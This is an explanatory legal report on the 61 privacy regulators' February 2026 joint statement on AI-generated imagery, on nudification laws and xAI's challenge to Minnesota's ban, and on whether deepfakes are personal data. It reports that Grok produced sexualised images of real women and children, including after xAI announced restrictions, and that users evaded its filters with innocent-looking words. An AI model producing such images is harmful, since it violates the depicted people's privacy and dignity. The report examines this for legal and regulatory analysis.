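# Data protection duties for AI image generators under the 2026 joint statement of 61 privacy regulators

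## What the 61 privacy regulators said on 23 February 2026

AI image generators are programs that make pictures or video from a written instruction, or alter a photograph that a user supplies. Many can reproduce a real person's face and body closely enough for viewers to mistake the result for a photograph. That can bring them under data protection law, the rules on how organisations handle information about people. On 23 February 2026, 61 of the public authorities that enforce those rules published the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, which sets out what they expect of organisations that develop or use such systems. The statement is two pages long, excluding the list of signatories, and creates no new law.

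The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced the statement on Monday 23 February in *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), and Arab News reported it the same day in *UK privacy watchdog warns over AI-generated images in joint statement* (2026). The statement is sometimes mistaken for a March document because some coverage came later. The lawyers Ravia and Hammer (2026) summarised it on 1 March in *61 Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery*.

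The signatories named no company, but when they published the statement, regulators in several countries were investigating Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualised images of real people. *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026) treated Grok as the test case.

### The basic terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), defines "personal information" as "information about an identifiable individual". The two definitions cover much the same information, and the joint statement uses the Canadian wording. People have rights over such information even if they are not a company's customers.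 This matters here because the depicted person (the real individual whom a generated image shows or appears to show) may never have used the generator.

The GDPR puts its main duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. "Processing" covers nearly anything an organisation can do with data, from collecting a photograph to altering or publishing it. A developer builds an image generator, and a deployer offers it to others or uses it in a product. Either or both may legally be controllers, depending on who decides why and how the data is processed. xAI is the developer of Grok, and its sister company X Corp. operates the social network X, where many people use Grok. PIPEDA, which has no separate category of controller, puts its duties on any organisation that collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activities.

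A data protection authority, or privacy regulator, is a public body that supervises and enforces data protection laws. Its powers depend on the country. An authority acting under the GDPR can fine a company and order it to stop processing personal data, while Canada's federal commissioner investigates and makes recommendations. The consequences of failing to meet the same expectation can therefore differ considerably between signatories.

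### The Global Privacy Assembly and its working group

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) is the worldwide forum of these authorities. They have met since 1979, first as the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, and took the present name in 2019, according to the GPA's *The Assembly and Executive Committee*. A seven-member committee runs the GPA. The GPA's *Participation in the Assembly* page gives more than 130 accredited members. After the September 2025 conference in Seoul, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, put the figure at over 140, from more than 90 countries.

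The members adopt resolutions at the annual conference when they want to speak as a body. *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (Guernsey Press, 2026) reports that the resolutions at the most recent conference, held in Brussels in November 2026, covered privacy-enhancing technologies and the use of AI with children's data in education, among other things. The statement on AI imagery was instead coordinated by a working group, and each authority decided for itself whether to sign. Fewer than half of the members did, and at least one signatory was not a member, since Panama's authority appears on the Global Privacy Assembly's list of observers. The text is therefore the position of the 61 authorities that signed it, and calling it "the GPA's position" is a little loose.

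The International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group coordinated the statement. The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) made the group permanent after its 2019 conference in Tirana. The GPA's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) describes the group's mandate as considering live enforcement issues and sharing experience and tactics, including experience of investigating multinational companies. Much of this happens in closed enforcement sessions, where members discuss cross-border matters; the subjects in 2022–23 were TikTok and ChatGPT. The group also keeps a handbook on cooperation and a map of transnational cases. Authorities from Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway co-chair it, and Guernsey's provides the secretariat.

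The group's members can investigate and issue fines under their own laws, but the group itself cannot. It can gather signatures for joint statements. Sixty-one authorities signed this one, compared with twelve for its 2023 statement on data scraping (the automated copying of information from websites) and sixteen for the 2024 follow-up.

### The text, part by part

The signatories begin by raising concerns about AI systems that generate realistic images and videos of identifiable people "without their knowledge and consent". They acknowledge that AI can bring benefits, but say the recent integration of image and video generators into widely accessible social media platforms has led to non-consensual intimate imagery (nude or sexual pictures of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent), defamatory depictions and other harmful content featuring real individuals. They are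 especially worried about children and other vulnerable groups. Their concern would also cover non-sexual images, such as a fabricated picture of a councillor taking a bribe.

The joint statement then reminds organisations that develop and use content generators that they must comply with the law that already applies to them, including data protection and privacy rules, and that creating a non-consensual intimate image can be a crime in many jurisdictions. The statement uses the word "must" only here. It says that "fundamental principles should guide" organisations, and it introduces its list of principles with "including", which leaves room for others.

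The first principle concerns safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful output. The signatories want "robust" safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the generation of non-consensual intimate imagery and other harmful material, particularly where children are depicted. A filter that blocks certain finished pictures addresses generation, but misuse of personal information can start earlier, for instance when a user uploads a stranger's holiday photograph.

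The regulators said organisations should be transparent about a system's capabilities, safeguards and acceptable uses, and about the consequences of misusing it. They did not ask for watermarks or labels on the images, although other laws may require them.

Individuals should also have an effective and accessible way to request the removal of harmful content involving personal information, and organisations should respond "rapidly". The signatories wrote "individuals", not "users", so a removal form open only to account holders would fit poorly with this principle. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, shortened the principle to "effective and accessible mechanisms to protect individuals" in its news release, *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. That summary omits both the removal of content and the speed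 of response, so anyone checking a product against the statement should use the full text.

The last of the four principles calls for enhanced safeguards for children and clear, age-appropriate information for children, parents, guardians and educators. The earlier principle on safeguards already mentions children as people whom an image might show. This one also covers children who may use a generator or who need to understand how one can be used against them.

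The authorities also "aim to share information on their approaches", which can include enforcement, policy and education, where appropriate and as far as their laws allow. They don't promise joint investigations, and sharing information about approaches is much more limited than sharing case files. The working group's co-chairs acknowledged to Jahangir that some laws restrict what authorities can share, such as personal data. But they said regulators can still discuss "the vast majority of compliance activities" to some extent, and that many have explicit legal provisions for exchanges with foreign counterparts.

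The signatories close by calling on organisations to engage proactively with regulators, to implement robust safeguards "from the outset", and to ensure that technological progress does not come at the expense of privacy, dignity, safety and other fundamental rights. The phrase "from the outset" adds to the principle on safeguards by setting when they are due, so a company that installs filters only after complaints arrive has acted too late, however good the filters are.

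The joint statement sets no deadlines, metrics or penalties. It does not define when a safeguard counts as robust or how many hours a rapid removal may take. It refers to organisations "developing and using" generators, but never uses the words developer, deployer, controller or deepfake. It also does not mention impact assessments or the lawful grounds for processing data. Those duties come from the underlying laws.

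Some commentary on the joint statement uses stronger language than the statement itself. Jahangir writes in her headline that regulators in 61 countries back enforcement, and in her article that they declared non-consensual intimate imagery a privacy violation. The signatories are 61 authorities from fewer than 61 countries (five are Canadian), and they wrote that creating such imagery can be a criminal offence. She also attributes to them the phrases "significant risks to individuals' privacy and personal data" and "serious harm", neither of which is in the statement. In the ICO (2026) announcement, William Malcolm, who signed for the UK regulator, added that his office expects those "developing and deploying" AI to act responsibly and "will take action" where it finds that they have not met their obligations. His warning covers only the ICO's own powers, and the other 60 authorities did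 not sign it.

### Legal force

The joint statement creates no legal duties of its own, because no legislature enacted it and no treaty backs it. A regulator that wanted to fine a company would have to base the fine on a provision of its own law. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told Jahangir that EU law defines and requires cooperation between authorities, whereas no international mechanism with legal effects binds the statement's signatories. She still thought the statement showed that the authorities see a big issue under the laws they enforce and are willing to act on it.

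The statement's practical value seems to lie in putting on record that the signatories, who apply data protection law in the first instance, regard AI image generation as subject to it. Ada Chung, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and a co-chair of the working group, told Marketing-Interactive that the statement sets out principles to guide organisations and reminds them to comply with existing law. After February 2026, a company will find it harder to claim that an investigation came as a surprise, at least before an authority that signed. Courts can still disagree with the regulators, and the statement would do little to persuade them because it contains no legal reasoning. It does not explain why a generated picture is personal data, or which company is responsible for the picture when a user typed the instruction.

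The reasoning has to be found in decisions on actual cases. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's Grok report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), covers an investigation into whether the two companies had valid consent and an appropriate purpose for using real people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. On 11 June 2026, the commissioner found that both companies had contravened PIPEDA on both points. The commissioner considered the matter unresolved because the companies had yet to demonstrate that their new safeguards were effective.

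Both findings rest on PIPEDA, as one would expect from the statement's reminder about existing law. The investigators deliberately limited their work to sexualised deepfakes. Their report is therefore strong evidence of how a signatory treats such images, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat defamatory ones, which the joint statement also covers.

### Who signed and who did not

Of the 61 signatories, 41 are national authorities, including those of the UK, Canada, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil, Nigeria, Korea and Singapore. Ten are regional or municipal authorities, such as those of Quebec and the city of Buenos Aires. Six come from territories such as Hong Kong, Jersey and Bermuda, and two from financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The other two are EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Global Privacy Assembly's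 *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) had admitted Singapore's and Ecuador's national authorities as members five months before the statement.

Ireland's signature is especially important in practice because, under the GDPR's "one stop shop", a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. For X, as Zanfir-Fortuna pointed out, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission, which had already opened an investigation into Grok.

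Only 13 of the 27 EU member states have a national authority on the list of signatories. Austria, Spain and Sweden are among those that don't. However, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, signed on behalf of the Board, which includes all the missing authorities. A company in Spain or Sweden would therefore be unwise to infer anything from its national authority's absence.

The absences outside the EU are harder to interpret. No US authority signed, and neither did Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission or Australia's federal regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authorities adopted joint statement on AI generated imagery* lists Australia and Spain among the signatories, which is misleading because the Australian signatory is Queensland's authority and the Spanish signatories are the Basque and Catalan authorities.

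A regulator's absence from the list is weak evidence that it disagreed with the statement. Signing was voluntary, and the list doesn't show whether an office wanted different wording, ran out of time or preferred to keep quiet about a pending case. Australia's federal regulator and Spain's national regulator both signed the working group's 2024 statement on data scraping, so neither routinely declines to sign. A missing signature also doesn't loosen any law, so Japanese and Australian privacy rules apply to image generators as they did before the statement.

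Jahangir attributes the American absence to the lack of a federal data protection regulator. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but this explanation is only partial. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Accredited Members 2023* lists the Federal Trade Commission, a member since 2010, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, so American bodies in the forum could have signed.

Regulators elsewhere can still apply their laws to American companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied PIPEDA to X Corp. and xAI, both US companies, because they had users, revenue and data flows in Canada. Penalties are harder to enforce. Zanfir-Fortuna cited Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company that regulators in the UK, Canada, Australia and several EU states pursued in parallel, as a "cautionary tale". When a company resists, she said, enforcement is virtually impossible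 unless the authorities in its home country help. The working group's co-chairs were more positive about the Clearview case, pointing to the company's exit from the Canadian market and the continuing UK court case over a £7.5 million fine. The exit was a real result, but it required only Clearview's own decision to leave. If a company stays in the market and refuses to pay, the lack of an American signature is a more serious gap than the lack of a Japanese or Australian one.

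## Identify the harms the statement names

The joint statement names only two kinds of harmful picture, non-consensual intimate imagery and defamatory depictions, and does not define "other harmful content". For children and other vulnerable groups, it mentions the risks of cyber-bullying and exploitation.

The authorities refer to "images and videos" because generators produce both, and any of the listed harms can occur in either medium. Manipulated video is therefore not a separate harm on the list. For example, a video manipulated to show a colleague undressed is an intimate image, and one manipulated to show a councillor taking a bribe is a defamatory depiction.

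The categories matter mainly because different laws apply to them. Many legislatures have criminalized creating or sharing non-consensual intimate images, while defamation is usually handled through private lawsuits. For some of the "other harmful content", data protection law may be the only law that clearly applies.

### What makes an image intimate

The joint statement doesn't define "intimate", and the laws that do define it differ on whether the term covers the kind of image that made Grok notorious, a photograph of a clothed woman altered at a user's request to show her in a bikini.

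In England and Wales, the test in section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 is whether a picture shows, or appears to show, someone in an "intimate state". That includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. "Exposed" also covers parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, parts covered only by underwear, and parts hidden behind something no bigger than underwear. A bikini hides about as much as underwear does, so a prosecutor could argue that a picture edited to show someone in an ordinary bikini qualifies. The defence could answer that the definition mentions underwear but not swimwear.

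The US Take It Down Act of 2025 has a narrower list: uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. An opaque bikini covers every body part on that list, so an ordinary edit that puts someone in one falls outside the Act. A generated picture also falls outside the Act if a reasonable viewer could tell it from an authentic one.

Minnesota's 2026 law is much broader. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The law uses the state criminal code's existing definition of "intimate part", which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Read literally,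 it covers realistically swapping a woman's jeans for a bikini, because the new picture shows her inner thighs. It does not cover changing only the colour of a bikini she was already wearing, since no new intimate part is shown.

The EU nudification ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, covers AI systems that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. An opaque bikini would ordinarily hide those parts. But the ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, and courts have not had time to interpret it.

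| Law | Opaque bikini added to a clothed photo | Bikini with the body visible through it |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Arguable | Yes |
| US Take It Down Act | No | Arguable |
| Minnesota | Probably yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Probably no | Probably yes |

All four laws also require the image to depict a real, identifiable person, at least when it shows an adult. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point out that official guidance doesn't specify how closely a generated figure must resemble someone. An edited photograph usually raises no difficulty because it still contains the person's likeness, but a picture generated entirely from a text prompt is harder to judge. In Minnesota, a name or other personal information displayed with the image can be enough to identify the person.

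These thresholds do not limit a privacy regulator. An edit that falls outside the criminal law because it leaves a little clothing on the person still uses their photograph without consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treated sexualised deepfakes as sensitive personal information and found that they can cause reputational, psychological and financial harm, including lost job opportunities and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

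### Where creation itself is a crime

Creating a non-consensual intimate image has been a crime in England and Wales since 6 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Someone who generates such an image of an adult commits the offence even if they show it to no one, unless they reasonably believed the adult consented. Asking someone else to create the image is also an offence. These offences do not extend to Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own criminal law.

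In the US, by contrast, the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, but not to create or possess one, as Mai and colleagues explain. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, reviewed 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images and found that several criminalise creation without clearly or consistently defining who the "creator" is. The word could mean the user who typed the request, the company that runs the app or the developer of the model. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a separate bill from the nudification law, proposed to make nudifying another person's image a crime in its own right.

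The distinction between creating an image and publishing it matters less on a service that publishes its output automatically. When a user asks the @Grok account for a picture in a public thread on X, the picture appears in the thread. In Grok's standalone app, others can see the picture only if the user shares it. A law that bans only publication would not cover someone who makes intimate images in the app and does not share them.

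The rules on children are stricter everywhere, and consent is irrelevant. Creating realistic sexual imagery of a child is a crime in England and Wales, where the law calls a generated picture a "pseudo-photograph", and a further offence covers cartoons and other unrealistic images. Creating a picture of an entirely invented child can therefore be a crime there. US federal law also prohibits creation, but the constitution limits the ban on purely synthetic images to those that are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. The joint statement doesn't deal with pictures of invented children, because it is about identifiable individuals.

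Legislators have also started to prohibit the tools. In England and Wales, Texas and Tennessee, the offences depend on the purpose for which someone made or supplied the tool, so it would be hard to convict anyone for making or supplying a general-purpose generator such as Grok. Minnesota's law depends on what the service does, whatever its purpose, so it could apply to Grok.

### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

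The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, application or other service from letting a user nudify a picture with it, or from nudifying one for the user. It exempts services that require substantial artistic or technical skill from the user, which would normally include conventional photo-editing software. It has no exception for parody or for the depicted person's consent. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and a depicted person can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

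Minnesota's ban on AI nudification passed with 197 legislators in favor and one against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. CBS News reported that the company called it "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means the state needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means available.

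xAI argued that the law could catch pictures of shirtless men and harmless images of people in swimwear, TechSpot reported. The statutory wording gives these examples some support, because the definition includes the breast "of a human being", not just a woman's, as well as the inner thigh. xAI also calculated that 100,000 offending images would cost a company $50 billion. That figure assumes that a court would impose the maximum penalty every time.

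Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, discussed another example from xAI's complaint, a picture of the politicians Chris Christie and JB Pritzker as sumo wrestlers. The law might cover it because it shows body parts that the original photographs didn't. The state could reply that no reasonable viewer would believe the bodies were real, although that defence weakens as generators improve. Indicator also cited the technology writer Mike Masnick, who doubted that the law would survive strict scrutiny, and suggested that the legislature should have exempted consensual uses and parody.

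Minnesota's reply focuses on xAI's choice to bring a facial challenge, meaning that it challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office told the court that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many valid applications. A few difficult examples about wrestlers and swimmers may not be enough to strike down a law that mostly applies to fake nudes.

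The courts have yet to decide that question. At the end of July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. In August, the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). Frank again refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited nearly three months to sue. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law while it considers xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to a CBS report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

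Appeal courts normally consider the chance of success before they grant such an order, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it doesn't establish that the law is unconstitutional. The appeal was still undecided on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026) suggested in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The Minnesota law requires neither intent nor knowledge, so a company with good filters could owe a penalty each time a user got round them. xAI says Grok has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them.

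### Defamatory depictions

Defamation is publishing a false statement, in words or pictures, that damages someone's reputation. Courts, not privacy regulators, decide defamation claims.

In England and Wales, a defamation claimant must show that the defendant published the picture to at least one other person, and that viewers would take it to be about the claimant. The picture must convey something that would lower the claimant in the eyes of right-thinking people. Since the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must also show that the publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the picture is false, because the defendant has to prove that what it conveys is true.

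American law is harder on claimants, who generally have to prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at least negligent. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Someone who generates a video of a councillor taking a bribe and posts it as real knows it is false, but actual malice is much harder to prove against someone who believes the video and reposts it.

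Whether a picture counts as satire depends on how an ordinary viewer would understand it. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused damages to a well-known preacher over a crude parody advertisement that nobody could reasonably have taken as fact. A video of the councillor swimming through banknotes would probably be safe for the same reason. A grainy, realistic clip of an envelope changing hands in a car park would not, even if its maker meant it as a joke.

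A label can change the meaning of a realistic picture. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a newspaper had printed pictures of two soap opera actors' faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The accompanying article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords rejected the actors' defamation claim because an ordinary reader would read the article as well as the pictures. Even with that explanation, the actors still had not consented. A company that relies on an "AI-generated" label might likewise avoid a defamation claim and still have produced a non-consensual intimate image.

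Labels also get lost when people share content. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a generated video in which the US vice-president Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. Its creator, Christopher Kohls, had marked it "PARODY". Elon Musk shared it on X without saying that it was a parody or that AI had generated it, and a Minnesota legislator reposted Musk's version. When Kohls and the legislator challenged Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes, the Eighth Circuit agreed that Kohls lacked standing to sue. The case was not about defamation, but it shows how a video that its maker clearly labelled as satire can look like a real recording to most of the people it reaches.

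### Other harmful content, children and vulnerable groups

Some pictures are cruel without being intimate or conveying a false claim. In January 2026, some users had Grok add blood and bruises to photographs of women. Neither of the named categories fits such a picture easily, because the woman may be fully dressed and a viewer may know that the injuries are fake. The statement's phrase "other harmful content" is broad enough to cover it.

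Criminal law is often narrower than the joint statement. In April 2026, Canadian MPs amended a criminal justice bill, C-16, to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" intimate images. They voted down a further proposal to include "sexualized or humiliating contexts", such as transparent bathing suits or a covering of blood or bruises. The drawback of the joint statement's breadth is that developers have to decide what "harmful" means before they can build a filter for it.

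Cyber-bullying and exploitation describe what people do with a picture. A teenager might pass a fake nude of a classmate around a school, or a stranger might threaten to publish one unless the child sends money or real photographs. In the second case, the harm can begin before anyone else sees the picture. Mai and colleagues cite a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos between 2024 and 2025, a figure from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material. The percentage is so large because the foundation found only 13 such videos in 2024, against more than 3,400 in 2025.

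The signatories don't say which other groups they consider vulnerable. Women are an obvious candidate on the evidence from Grok.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada traced how xAI added Grok's image features. Grok could generate images from August 2024. xAI extended this to the @Grok account in March 2025, and about a month later users could tell the account to edit existing pictures. A new model in July, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving the face of the person in the original photograph.

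On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other users had posted. As use of the feature spread over the following days, people began to produce sexualised images of real women and children. xAI and X Corp. blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". The companies said they became aware of the problem and started investigating on 28 December. The same day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, estimating their ages at 12 to 16.

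The practice drew worldwide press coverage in the first days of January. On 9 January X limited the @Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers, but everyone else could still use the edit button and Grok's own app and website. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but some still did so afterwards. The Canadian commissioner opened his investigation on 15 January.

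The design of the service partly explains the speed. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, compare it with the older way of making such images, in which the user had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool and usually the photograph were already there, and the @Grok account published the result in its reply.

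### How many images Grok produced

Estimates for the period around New Year range from thousands of sexualised images an hour to more than ten thousand. The Canadian commissioner cited several of these estimates but took no position on the exact volume.

One press figure, more than 6,000 an hour, came from an analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The New York Times reported a total of 1.8 million sexualised images, which the commissioner dates from 29 December to 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated about 3 million over the same eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the roughly 4.6 million that the @Grok account had posted.

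| Estimate | Period | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day analysis in the press | 5–6 January | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 29 December–8 January | 1.8 million | about 6,800 |
| CCDH, all ages | 29 December–8 January | about 3 million | about 11,400 |
| CCDH, children only | 29 December–8 January | about 23,000 | about 87 |

The hourly averages for the longer periods assume eleven full days, or 264 hours. The New York Times described nine days of posts, which would raise its average to about 8,300. The CCDH's figure is still much higher, probably mainly because the two organisations counted different things. The newspaper counted sexualised images of women, while the CCDH included men and children. The CCDH also counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so its 3 million includes many pictures that would not be intimate under the Take It Down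 Act.

A more serious problem with using any of these totals as a count of victims is that the CCDH examined the finished pictures without the requests behind them. It could not tell how many depicted a real person who had not consented, and how many showed an invented person or someone who had edited a photograph of herself. The Canadian commissioner nevertheless called the 3 million "sexualized deepfakes", which the method cannot support.

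AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits online platforms, measured shares and didn't estimate a total. It analysed over 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2%, about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Going by the published breakdown, most of those 400 were not sexualised, and 30 showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The share of images with minimally dressed people had fallen to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X restricted image replies to subscribers and before xAI announced the ban on revealing edits.

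A count of requests gives a much lower number. Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, or about 610 an hour. The count covered only one type of request, and some attempts may not have produced a picture. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material after reports from users in Canada. That figure includes only posts that users reported and the company agreed to remove, so it is a poor measure of how much of this material Grok produced. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to provide a breakdown for the standalone app.

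The most careful measurement covers a later period. In a November 2026 study, Fontana and colleagues sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. They used an AI model to check whether the user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or between 2.94% and 3.05% of the image conversations. The automated count was therefore about 75% too high, which is a reason for some caution about the January totals as well.

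The 1,500 cases work out at fewer than two an hour, but only within the sample. The researchers didn't know how many conversations Grok had in total, so their percentage can't be converted into an hourly rate for all of X. Comparing it directly with the AI Forensics figures can't show a decline either, because a picture of a person in minimal clothing is not necessarily non-consensual. The study does show that Grok was still complying with such requests throughout the period, weeks after xAI announced its restrictions.

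The requests were also more varied than the word "nudification" suggests. About 60% of the abusive conversations involved making the person's appearance more revealing, 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and only 5% involved a change into swimwear. The categories overlap. Some users asked for a different pose, a more transparent fabric or larger body parts, often in small steps. A filter for requests to undress someone would miss many of these.

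Around 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Celebrities and online content creators each made up about a quarter of the targets, and 23% were private individuals.

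## Decide whether a generated picture is personal data

Data protection law applies to a generated picture only if the picture is personal data. Regulators treat a fake nude as information about the person it appears to show, even though the body in it isn't a real person's and the picture reveals nothing true about that person.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada started from the wording of PIPEDA, which covers information "about" an identifiable individual, whether or not it is true. The commissioner accepted that the traits shown in a deepfake may be invented, but found that the picture was still personal information of the person depicted because it "appears to be about a specific individual".

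In Europe, the argument that inaccurate information can be personal data starts from the right to correct it, which would otherwise be pointless. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, made this point in 2007.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with false information about a real person in its *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025. An unidentified user of a Romanian marketplace website had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). The Court treated the advertisement as her personal data, which nobody in the case disputed. Because the photographs were real, the Court did not have to consider generated ones.

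### The GDPR definition, element by element

The definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR has four elements, and a generated picture has to satisfy all of them.

"Any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. The term also covers pictures, and in *Ryneš* (2014) the Court treated home security footage of recognisable people as personal data.

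Information "relates to" a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and any one of those links is enough. A generated video of a councillor taking a bribe relates to him by its content, because it shows him. It may also relate to him by its purpose, if someone made it to discredit him, and by its effect, if he loses his seat because of it. The same information can relate to two people. The comments in *Nowak* were also the examiner's personal data, so a record of who requested a deepfake and the words they used is probably the personal data of both the user and the person depicted.

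A "natural person" is a living human being, which excludes companies and, under the GDPR, the dead.

"Identifiable" is the hardest element to apply. A person can be identifiable without being named. The test covers all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. A means doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because the law prohibits using it or because using it would take disproportionate effort. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a website operator's records of visitors' IP addresses could be personal data, because the operator had legal means of obtaining the information needed to identify the visitors from others.

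### Whose knowledge counts: EDPS v SRB

The company that runs an image generator often does not know who is in a picture. It could argue that a woman whom only her friends would recognise is anonymous to the company. The leading ruling on that kind of argument is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (*EDPS v SRB*).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments after the bank collapsed. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code replacing each commenter's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. This is pseudonymisation, which separates data from the information needed to identify people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, found that the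 SRB should have told the commenters about sharing their comments with Deloitte.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the safeguards really prevented Deloitte from identifying the people who wrote the comments, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, although they remained so for the SRB. The SRB still had a duty to inform those people because, as the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains, that duty depends on whether the controller can identify people when it collects their data. The case arose under the separate data protection law for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that law's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

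An image company could quote the part about Deloitte in its defence, but this defence seems weak for most deepfakes. The Court also confirmed an earlier ruling that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to people who can identify the person concerned. The data are then personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the controller. When the @Grok account posts a picture in a public thread, the recipients include anyone who knows the woman. Even in a private app, a user who uploads a colleague's photograph knows who she is, and the company gives the result to that user. The defence seems strongest when neither the user nor any likely viewer could recognise the person.

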